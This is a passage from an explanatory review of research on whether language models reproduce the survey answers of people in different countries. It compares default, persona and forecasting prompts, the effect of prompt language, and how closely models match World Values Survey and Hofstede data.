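Both simulated panels get perfect scores on the Jensen–Shannon, Wasserstein and variance measures, because those measures are calculated one question at a time. But the first panel contains too few consistent traditionalists, and the second has nobody who is religious and thinks mothers should go out to work. A developer using either panel would test a chatbot on the wrong mix of people.

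*Beyond Marginal Distributions* checked for this problem with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East. It gave a small model, Phi-3, a persona prompt for each group and compared its answers with those of OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions trained on Reddit posts from such groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the real share of people choosing each answer for eight of the ten groups.

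The study then calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the groups, and compared the pattern with the one in the human data. A perfect match would score 1. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999, the persona prompts 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. Both approaches reproduced these correlations poorly, and OpinionGPT did slightly worse although it was better on single questions.

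These correlations are between the average answers of groups, because the study sampled each answer separately, so no simulated individual answered the whole survey. Libovický asked all the questions within each conversation and treated each conversation as one respondent. The Mistral setup that came close to American averages had a correlation pattern 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, like those of the second simulated panel in the table.

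Newer models have the same problem. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Luna, the median correlation between questions was 0.36 for simulated respondents and 0.22 for humans. Models may predict these correlations better than they reproduce them when simulating respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that they predict fairly well which attitudes go together in a population. Training can help. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) used one trained component to estimate how common each answer is and another to estimate which answers occur together. This brought the correlations closer to the human data without making single answers less accurate, but it did not close the gap.

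The missing structure also affects the cultural map, whose two scales exist because certain answers tend to correlate among people. A researcher can apply the same weights to a model's ten answers and get a point on the map, but if those answers don't correlate in the model, the point may not mean what it would for a country.

### Limits of the human reference

The human data also have problems. The World Values Survey conducted the 64 surveys in its latest completed round between 2017 and 2022, so people in different countries may have answered years apart, some before the COVID-19 pandemic began and others after.

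Some countries also lack answers to some questions, which can happen when a national team leaves out a sensitive one. Nguyen and Ahmad found complete data on the map's ten questions for only 88 countries, compared with the 107 that Tao and colleagues used. The gaps aren't always where one might expect, since most of the difference came from missing answers in several European countries, while the Jordanian team did ask about homosexuality in the World Values Survey in 2018.

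It is harder to know whether people answer such questions honestly. A Jordanian woman who has doubts about God may not share them with an interviewer she doesn't know. *In Search of Self-Censorship* looked for signs of fear by comparing how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip less sensitive ones. In many authoritarian countries, people skipped the government questions no more often than people in democracies did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a frightened person can give a safe answer instead of skipping the question, and the study covered politics, not religion or sex.

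Whether people answer interviewers candidly matters more for some uses than others. A simulated survey should reproduce what people tell interviewers, but a simulated user choosing between private chatbot replies should perhaps reflect what people would say in private, which the WVS can't measure.

A country is also only a rough substitute for a culture. The World Values Survey samples adults who have lived in a country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. A Syrian who moved to Amman seven months before the interviews can therefore be part of Jordan's sample.

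The questions may not measure the same thing in every country. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute over an index of "emancipative values", closely related to the self-expression scale. One analysis found that only the index's "pro-choice" part can be compared across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index and gave his name to the map, considers the standard behind such criticism too strict. If the critics are right, comparing a model with a country one question at a time is safer than comparing their positions on the map, though it doesn't remove the problem.

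### What the doubts leave standing

All ten of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from that of the GPT models in Tao and colleagues' study. Random noise should have scattered them across the map. A shared bias in the questionnaire could produce this clustering, but it would have to recur in quite different tests. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews studies using Hofstede's questions, the WVS and opinion polls, and repeatedly reports answers close to Western ones, including in other languages. It also cites tests with Arabic text in which models favoured Western names and norms. There are exceptions, such as a study in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questions matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

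Didenko and colleagues found some support for comparing models with each other. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable choices that reflect opposite values. The models' rankings were more similar than chance would predict across different roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both value scales. But some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and the scores themselves changed a lot. On average, models picked the secular or emancipative choice 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. That choice was usually listed second, and the order was fixed, so a model that tends to pick the second option would have scored higher. No humans answered the scenarios, so the study can't show which country any model resembles.

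Survey scores are therefore reliable enough to show that models tend to lean toward Western answers when no country is named, especially on the self-expression scale. "Western" is a loose description of two of the Qwen models, which scored too high on the secular scale to fit on Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. A model can be placed next to a particular country only if the result holds across several wordings and formats. Matching a country's answer shares also doesn't prove that a model represents its people.

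Small improvements from naming a country are also in doubt. GPT-5.4 improved by an average of 0.031 over many questions when given a country persona. Averaging reduces random noise but not the effect of a format that every question shares, and Khan and colleagues' format changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114. The two figures measure different things, but a gain as small as 0.031 needs to be repeated with the answer options reversed before anyone relies on it.

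## What models answer when no country is named

How far a country persona has to shift a model's answers depends on where the model's default answers lie. The default answers of the model that Durmus and colleagues tested in 2023 most closely matched those of places ranging from the United States to parts of South America. Some later studies place the default in America and others in northern Europe, and one argues that it matches no human culture.

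### The GPT models and their successors

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. For four of them, the nearest countries and the distance to Jordan, the farthest country in each case, were:

| Model | Three nearest countries | Distance to the nearest | Distance to Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | 0.24 | 5.14 |
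| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand | 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland, Iceland | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | 0.20 | 4.10 |

The United States is not on any of these lists. On this map, the default answers were closer to Nordic or Dutch values than to American ones, probably because Americans are more religious than most northern Europeans.

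All five models leaned toward self-expression values. They differed more on the scale from traditional to secular values, with no steady trend across successive versions. Tao and colleagues suggested that the lean toward self-expression might come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of a US-based development team. They tested only one company's models, and only in English, so they couldn't tell these causes apart.

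Those models are now old. Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 1.28 on the self-expression scale, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o, but one moderate Claude model isn't enough to show a trend. The small Chinese model Yi-6B scored 3.28 on that scale and 0.53 on the secular one, almost exactly the average position of the GPT models in the earlier study (3.35 and 0.50). Its scores, like those of the Chinese Qwen models on the same map, suggest that the lean doesn't require an American developer.

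### The United States and the world average

Ten questions are a thin basis for ranking countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 World Values Survey questions and the answers of people in 66 countries and regions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to write out a percentage for each answer option. The score for a country is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between those percentages and the real ones, so a perfect match scores 1. For DeepSeek-R1 the extremes were:

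- **Best matches:** the United States (0.897), Chile (0.895), Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada.
- **Worst matches:** Egypt (0.786), Myanmar (0.788), Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China.

DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well, yet China was among the six countries it matched worst. Other models, such as GPT-4, showed a similar pattern across countries. GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.862.

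Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia are surprising countries to find alongside the United States. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 learned Chilean views from the large amount of Spanish text online and Mongolian views indirectly, from regional media. Their results also suggest a more ordinary explanation. The average of all the countries' answers matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Opinion in those countries therefore seems to lie near the middle of the world's range, so many moderate sets of answers would resemble it.

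The same comparison helps show whether the default is an average across countries rather than the view of any particular one. Liu and colleagues propose such an average as an ideal, since no model can match every country at once. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from that average. They matched the United States about as well as the average did, matched some developed countries better, and matched most countries worse, particularly developing ones like Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. Almost any answers that depart from the average will fit many countries worse, so the number of poorly matched countries proves little. It is more telling that the countries matched better were developed ones.

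A test of everyday advice points more directly to America. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model 9,261 situations drawn from guides to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host. In Indonesia the host would put it aside and open it later. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of other countries.

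Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity just before it began to answer, with and without a country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed this activity less than naming any other country did, even in Qwen, a Chinese model. They conclude that a model given no country behaves as if the prompt had named the United States. Naming a country also tended to help more when it changed the activity more, and this held with the English-speaking countries left out (correlations of 0.40 to 0.59). The United States might change the activity less because its name is familiar, but familiarity alone wouldn't obviously explain this correlation.

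This result and the cultural map can both be right, because customs are different from values. A model could give American advice about birthday presents and Swedish answers about abortion.

### Where the answers match WEIRD countries

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked which features of a country predict that a model will answer like its people. They ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched those of each of five older models, then by each of the five WEIRD traits. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

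Democracy, measured by political rights, was the best predictor for every model (0.30 to 0.42). Wealth was a weak predictor (0.15 to 0.18). Whether a country was Western mattered somewhat for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 (0.23 to 0.28) and less for Qwen (0.14) and BLOOM (0.11), which was trained on text in 46 languages. "Democratic" therefore describes these defaults better than "Western" or "rich".

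Zhou and colleagues then took the fifth of questions on which the models' answers were closest to those of WEIRD countries and sorted them into five themes. Their examples come from GPT-3.5. The percentages show how many people in each country gave the model's answer:

| Theme | GPT-3.5's answer | Closest country | Most different country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral values | Beating one's wife is never justified | New Zealand, 91% | Tajikistan, 23% |
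| Politics and government | Quite a lot of confidence in bodies such as the police | Germany, 60% | Libya, 31% |
| Social participation and trust | Quite a lot of confidence in bodies such as the World Health Organization | Canada, 50% | Morocco, 24% |
| Immigration and diversity | Immigration strengthens cultural diversity | Netherlands, 71% | Iraq, 19% |
| Security and social order | Police or soldiers never interfere in people's private lives | Singapore, 77% | Kenya, 23% |

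The study suggests that these themes may explain why models match WEIRD countries, but the themes only describe where the match is close. A question that the whole world answers the same way would also have scored well. The last row measures experience rather than values. A Kenyan answers it by reporting what the police do in their neighbourhood, which a model can't do because it doesn't live anywhere.

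Zhou and colleagues also had three models judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They found violations in 11.9% of GPT-4's answers and 15.6% of BLOOM's, and argue that less WEIRD models are more likely to give discriminatory answers. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-3.5 (13.9%) and Qwen (14.0%) had almost equal rates despite their different WEIRD scores, and GPT-4 was one of the judges. But the worry is reasonable. Simulated Tajiks who always say that wife-beating is never justified would misrepresent Tajikistan, where 23% of people say so, but few developers would want to train an assistant on the accurate answers.

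### English, or Western values?

Models might lean toward the West because researchers question them in English, because the developer is American, or because developers everywhere use much the same text and training methods. The three explanations make different predictions about whose answers a model's will resemble:

| Source of the lean | American model asked in Chinese | Chinese model asked in English | Chinese model asked in Chinese |
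|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | Chinese people | Americans | Chinese people |
| The developer's country | Americans | Chinese people | Chinese people |
| Shared text and methods | Americans | Americans | Americans |

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested all these combinations. They took ten models from American companies, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Each model answered two questionnaires:

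- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
- The second consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. Here the comparison was with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

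The models answered in English and in Chinese, and as a Chinese person, as an American or with no nationality given. They answered 20 times in each condition, and the researchers averaged the results. The researchers then standardized each person's and each model's ratings, which removed any general preference for high or low numbers and left only the relative ratings of the items. They calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which is 1 when the two patterns are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

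All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The next table shows how much closer their answers were to Americans' when the prompt named no nationality and each group's answers were compared with the model's answers in the same language. The numbers below that show how much similarity increased when the language, persona or developer matched the respondents' country.

| | Moral Foundations | World Values Survey |
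|---|---|---|
| American lead | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Gain from a matching language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Gain from a matching persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Gain from a matching developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Together the three gains come to about a fifth of the American lead on the first questionnaire and less than a third on the second. These sums are rough because the effects interact, but no single effect comes close to removing the lead. The pattern fits the last row of predictions, with a small effect from the language of the question and almost none from the developer's country.

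Some questions contribute more to the lead than others. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, it shrank by about a third when Haslett and colleagues left out the care statements, which Americans and models rated highly but Chinese participants gave only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

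Because some models refused certain questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, the survey comparison without personas included only fifteen models. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. Part of the models' greater similarity to Americans on this questionnaire may therefore reflect the two samples more than the models, although the gap was much larger for all twenty models than for the Chinese average.

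The study also compared only two countries. A model that answered exactly like a Swede would probably count as "closer to Americans" too. The results are good evidence that Chinese models don't default to Chinese values, but they can't show that the default values are specifically American, so the title slightly overstates the findings.

### Models built for India

Chinese companies build models for a world market, so they may have little reason to make them answer like Chinese people. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested the shared-methods explanation on a harder case. It compared six models trained for Indian users, such as Sarvam-M and Nanda, with six general models, including GPT-4o.

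When asked questions in English with no country named, every model built for India was farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was.

Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They subtracted each model's similarity to Americans from its similarity to Indians, then divided by the difference between the two populations. The resulting score runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, and no model leaned significantly toward India. In the undivided differences, three of the six Indian models leaned significantly toward the United States and the other three were close to neutral.

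One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% said "very good" or "somewhat good" and 17% said "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". This exaggerates agreement in the same way as the 2023 model's near-unanimous preference for democracy over a strong economy.

Another 19% of Indians refused to answer the question, and refusal counts as one of the options in the data. A model that always picks a substantive answer will therefore look somewhat less similar to Indians. This can't explain the 98%, but it may make models look more American than they are on other questions that many Indians declined to answer.

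Asking in Hindi helped only a little, moving the Indian models' scores toward India by an average of 0.06. Just two of them ended up with a significant Indian lean, of 7% and 4%. On the map, the switch to Hindi brought the Indian models 18% closer to India, but this was because they moved closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction. Their English answers had been farther from India than Americans' answers are.

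The models may also have learned less about India than about the United States. Sarvam-M correctly answered 87% of questions about American customs and 79% of those about Indian ones. The test had only 20 American and 46 Indian questions, and some of the gap could come from the Indian questions being harder. But a model that has learned little about Indian life may fall back on whatever is most common in its training text.

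### What a change of language does

Language has some effect, and a few studies find a substantial one. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reported that GPT gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English, emphasizing relationships and context, and that the Chinese model ERNIE did the same. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes that conclusion. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and ErnieBot reflect different cultural outlooks.

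These findings conflict less with the others than they seem to. A model's answers can shift toward Chinese ones when the question is in Chinese and still be closer to American ones. Two models can also differ in the way one would expect from where they were developed, while both give answers closer to American ones. Comparing models only with each other, or only across languages, doesn't show which country's answers they are closest to.

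Liu and colleagues found that asking questions in Chinese raised the models' average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837. DeepSeek-R1's match rose from 0.817 to 0.850, still well below its 0.897 match with the United States in English. Asking in German raised the average match with Germany by nearly as much, from 0.841 to 0.861. Since Germany is a Western country, the gains may not come from a shift away from Western values. Respondents also saw the translated questionnaire, so matching its wording could help in any country.

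In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave 13 survey questions about whether actions are justifiable to GPT-4o-mini, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. In countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language's average by its share of the interviews.

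The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the differences didn't follow language families. The answers matched people's real answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues also found that Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in reality, mostly because of the questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these questions, the model's answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries.

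*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, found something similar with 16 languages. It grouped the languages by the models' answers and compared the groups with a map of civilizations, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings. The median score across 330 ways of doing the analysis was 0.03. The models' answers do change with the language, but the differences have little to do with where the speakers live.

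Interviewers used Arabic in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Morocco, so even a model that responded perfectly to language couldn't give one set of Arabic answers that was right for all four. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) studied Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural* and likewise concluded that a model skilled in a language doesn't necessarily reflect its speakers' values.

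### Answers that few people give

On some subjects the default isn't Western either. In almost every language, GPT-4o-mini's answers condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims more strongly than people in most countries do. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but in many languages the model's answers were closer to the middle of the scale.

Advice from newer models also goes beyond the West in places. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey answers from ten countries. Most prompts used the local language, the country's name or both.

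The advice was 0.82 points too individualist for India and 0.68 points too individualist for Germany. If the default were simply Western, the advice should have been much closer to German views. For Japan it was 0.43 points too collectivist, and the models were more deferential than the survey answers on whether to challenge a manager. These figures are rough because the study had to pair each dilemma with a loosely related survey question. For example, it compared advice on arranged marriage with opinions on divorce.

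Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* that models have a "machine culture" of their own. They gave American and Chinese models eight psychological tasks in English and Chinese, such as deciding which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. Americans tend to pair the two animals, while East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky. The American and Chinese models differed in the way that people do on only seven of 18 measures, and answers in the two languages differed that way on eight.

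That is a fair argument against treating a model as an American or Chinese person. But most of the tasks concern styles of thinking and feeling, so they provide little evidence about whether a default on divorce or religion is Western. Correcting a simulated Jordanian may therefore mean making its answers less Western on divorce and abortion, and closer to ordinary human leniency on fare dodging.

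## What changes when the model is told a country

The simplest way to change a default answer is to mention a country in the prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with a prompt that only changes the language. For Egypt, translated from Arabic, they read:

| Prompt | Words added to the question | Whose answer it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | None | Nobody's in particular |
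| User's country | "I am from Egypt." | The model's, given to an Egyptian |
| Country persona | "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | An Egyptian's, with the model playing the part |
| Forecasting prompt | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | An Egyptian's, as a prediction |

The study put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, leaving out questions that make little sense for a model, such as how healthy it feels. It used 13 language-country pairs: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

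For each pair, the human reference group was people who took the survey in that language, so "Canada" here means French-speaking Canadians and "India" means Hindi speakers. All the prompts were also in the local language, and the study therefore never tested an English prompt about Egypt.

### Playing a person and predicting one

With no country named, GPT-5.4's English answers were on average 0.344 away from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A country persona cut this gap to 0.313. The forecasting prompt cut it from 0.343 to 0.270 (the starting points differ slightly because the model left different questions unanswered). Role-play therefore closed about 9% of the gap and forecasting about 21%. The same calculation for every model and prompt gives:

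| Share of the default gap closed | Language only | User's country | Country persona | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

None of these figures could reach 100%, since a single answer can't match a population that disagrees with itself.

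Forecasting did better than role-play in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. The difference was sometimes large. For Russia, GPT-5.4's gap shrank by 0.081 when it predicted a Russian's answers, but by only 0.012 when it played a Russian.

Claude is the exception. Forecasting beat role-play in only seven of its 13 pairs, about what chance would give, and all three prompts that named a country helped it equally. Its answers shifted by an average of 0.150 when the user came from the country and 0.209 when Claude was asked for a forecast, but the larger shift brought them no closer to people's answers than the smaller one did.

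A model that ignores "I am from Egypt" has done nothing wrong, because the statement isn't an instruction. Whether an assistant should change its opinion of divorce because the user is Egyptian is a separate question, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on it. A developer who wants a simulated user should ask for one, because mentioning where the user lives had less effect than a persona on three of the four models, and no more effect than a persona on Claude.

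Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages. None of them did better at forecasting than at role-play:

| Reduction in the gap | Country persona | Forecasting prompt | GPT-5.4's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-8B, three Arabic-speaking countries | 0.004 | −0.022 | 0.114 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, Russia | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| Airavata, India | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.093 |

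YandexGPT played Russians slightly better than GPT-5.4 did. But the advantage of forecasting may depend on a model being large and capable. These three models are too small to show what a leading model built for Arabic or Hindi would do.

### The questions models don't answer

A gap covers only the questions that a model answers. GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to 97–100% of them, Qwen to 96–99%, Claude to 92–93% and Gemini to 79–86%. Gemini's missing answers were mostly refusals when the prompt mentioned a country, most often in Arabic and less often in Russian and Hindi. Claude refused much less often, but its refusals were also concentrated in Arabic.

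Gemini's refusals make its results harder to trust. Its forecasts reduced the gap by 0.075, just ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.073, but Gemini answered 79.0% of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered 96.7%. If Gemini refused the questions on which it would have been most wrong, its score is too high. It could also be too low, since Arabic-speaking countries were among those where the models gained most. Either way, the refusals are a problem for anyone simulating Egyptians, because a panel that won't discuss certain subjects in Arabic can't be used to study them.

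### Changing the language

Wedgwood and colleagues always combined a country's name with its language, so separating the two requires another study. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models between November 2024 and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used 39 World Values Survey items and all 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire, in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Native speakers corrected the translations. The researchers ran every combination 12 times and collected 332,640 answers.

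When a prompt gave no perspective, GPT-4 sometimes said leisure time was "very important" in its life and sometimes said it was "not at all important" because an AI doesn't need leisure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore left such prompts out of their main comparison and used three others. Two were in the local language, one asking for the perspective of "a human" and the other naming a nationality. The third named the nationality in English.

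They then checked, one question at a time, whether the countries for which the models gave high answers were also the countries where people gave high answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models reproduced the pattern of differences between countries perfectly. The averages, for the 23 survey questions with enough variation and for Hofstede's six dimensions, were:

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede |
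|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming the nationality improved the match with survey respondents much more than changing the language did. When the prompt already named the nationality, switching from English to the local language made the match worse. This is surprising because respondents had answered in the local language and the official translations sometimes differ in meaning, so a prompt in that language should have had an advantage. The survey's German version of "having casual sex", for example, refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships.

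Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only the language, which moved three of their four models away from people's answers. Their test was easier, though. It compared the models' Arabic answers with those of everyone interviewed in Arabic, so the models didn't have to infer whether the user was Egyptian or Moroccan.

In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) had GPT-3.5 simulate 7,286 participants in an experiment on populist news. The real participants had read a story predicting economic trouble, which in some versions blamed politicians or immigrants, and then rated their agreement with five statements. Stating the participants' country of residence brought the simulated reactions closer to the real ones, while prompting in their native languages made the match worse. Fourteen of the 15 countries were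 European and the other was Israel, so the harm from native-language prompts isn't limited to non-Western languages.

One possible reason is that models are worse at most languages than at English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models across 13 locales, using questions about local culture and questions unrelated to any culture, in both English and the local language. The culture-free questions showed how much a model lost by working in a weaker language. After adjusting for that loss, models had better access to local knowledge in the local language in nearly all settings. Better language skills might therefore make local-language prompts more useful. But the study tested factual knowledge, and a model that recalls more about Turkey in Turkish could still give American opinions on divorce.

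Models also don't seem to treat a prompt's language as enough evidence of where the user lives. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) compared how likely a model was to give the correct local answer when an English prompt stated the cultural context and when the question was translated with no context stated. They call the first likelihood minus the second the explicit–implicit localization gap, and found that stating the context significantly improved the answers. The models had the local information but often didn't use it when the question was only translated.

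### Personas that still match the Dutch and the Americans

The correlations by question show whether a model varies its answers between countries in the right way. They don't show which country its answers resemble overall. For that, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté took all 23 survey questions together and correlated the models' answers with those of each country's people. These are the correlations with the country that each prompt was aimed at:

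| Country | Local language, "a human" | Local language, nationality named | English, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
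| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On this measure, using the local language helped very little once the prompt named the nationality. The difference between the top four countries and the rest is far larger than any difference between prompts. All ten models showed this gap between countries, including the French model Mistral and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Japan is in the top group because Japanese people's own answers to these questions resemble those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch.

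India is the worst case of drift. When the English prompt asked for an Indian's perspective, the models' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of Indians, compared with 0.72 for Americans, 0.67 for Germans and 0.57 for the Dutch.

Only the persona prompted in English to give an Arab perspective clearly broke the pattern. Its answers matched all four of the usual countries less well, but they didn't match Egyptians' answers especially closely either. They correlated at 0.48 with Egyptians' answers, 0.67 with Iranians', 0.62 with Turks' and 0.57 with Indians'. The Arab persona matched Iranians, Turks and Indians better than their own personas did. This looks more like a general shift toward religious and conservative answers than knowledge of Egypt. However, the Egyptian figure is based on fewer questions because the survey there didn't ask about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex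 or sex before marriage.

These correlations ignore how high or low the answers are overall, so a model whose answers for Indians were all too high by the same fraction of the scale would still get a perfect 1. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report no tests of statistical significance, and their experiments ended in April 2025. But most of the gaps remained for the newer models in the other study, so the problem persists.

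### Religion is easier than trust

Both studies found that naming a country works best on religion. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked how important religion is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important):

| Country | People | Models, local language only | Models, nationality named in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| India | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.27 |
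| United States | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.28 |
| Russia | 2.46 | 3.13 | 2.40 |
| China | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.29 |

Naming the nationality brought almost all of these averages close to the real ones, although simulated Indians were more religious than real Indians. On this question, changing the prompt's language instead worked poorly. When asked in Arabic, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 3.50, which is less religious than the average for any population in the table.

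The models' success on one question about religion doesn't extend to all of them. The survey also asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Religious faith was chosen by 82% of Egyptians, 55% of Iranians and 44% of Turks. Models simulating people from those countries chose it 31%, 9% and 8% of the time across the three prompts. Almost all their lists included responsibility and tolerance, which left less room for faith. The eleven options also always appeared in the same order, with faith ninth, which may have reduced its share a little. Still, a simulated Turk who calls religion important but leaves faith off this list is a poor guide to what Turkish parents want their children to learn.

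Wedgwood and colleagues found that forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's gap by 0.187 on religion and science, by 0.111 on work and economic fairness, and by 0.076 on morality. Gemini showed a similar pattern. Qwen's gap shrank on religion (by 0.187) and on gender and equality (by 0.090), but widened slightly on democracy (by 0.014) and on trust in people and institutions (by 0.022). The individual questions that improved most included the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. Questions about fair elections, corruption and confidence in institutions were among the worst.

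GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians trust their institutions far more than they do, and it failed to predict the very high trust that Chinese respondents report. Its predictions for several low-trust countries were too close to the world average. On science, it predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic than the average person, but they are less optimistic.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do better on differences that outsiders can easily see. Travel guides, novels and news reports all mention things like Egypt being more religious than Britain. How much Egyptians trust the courts is harder to learn from such text, and that trust can change after a scandal or an election.

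Another reason is that countries differ a great deal on religion and casual sex, so a model can get their order roughly right without knowing much about any of them. Countries differ much less on whether science has made the world better off, so small errors can scramble the order. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found negative correlations on that question, and on the importance of politics, under most of their prompts.

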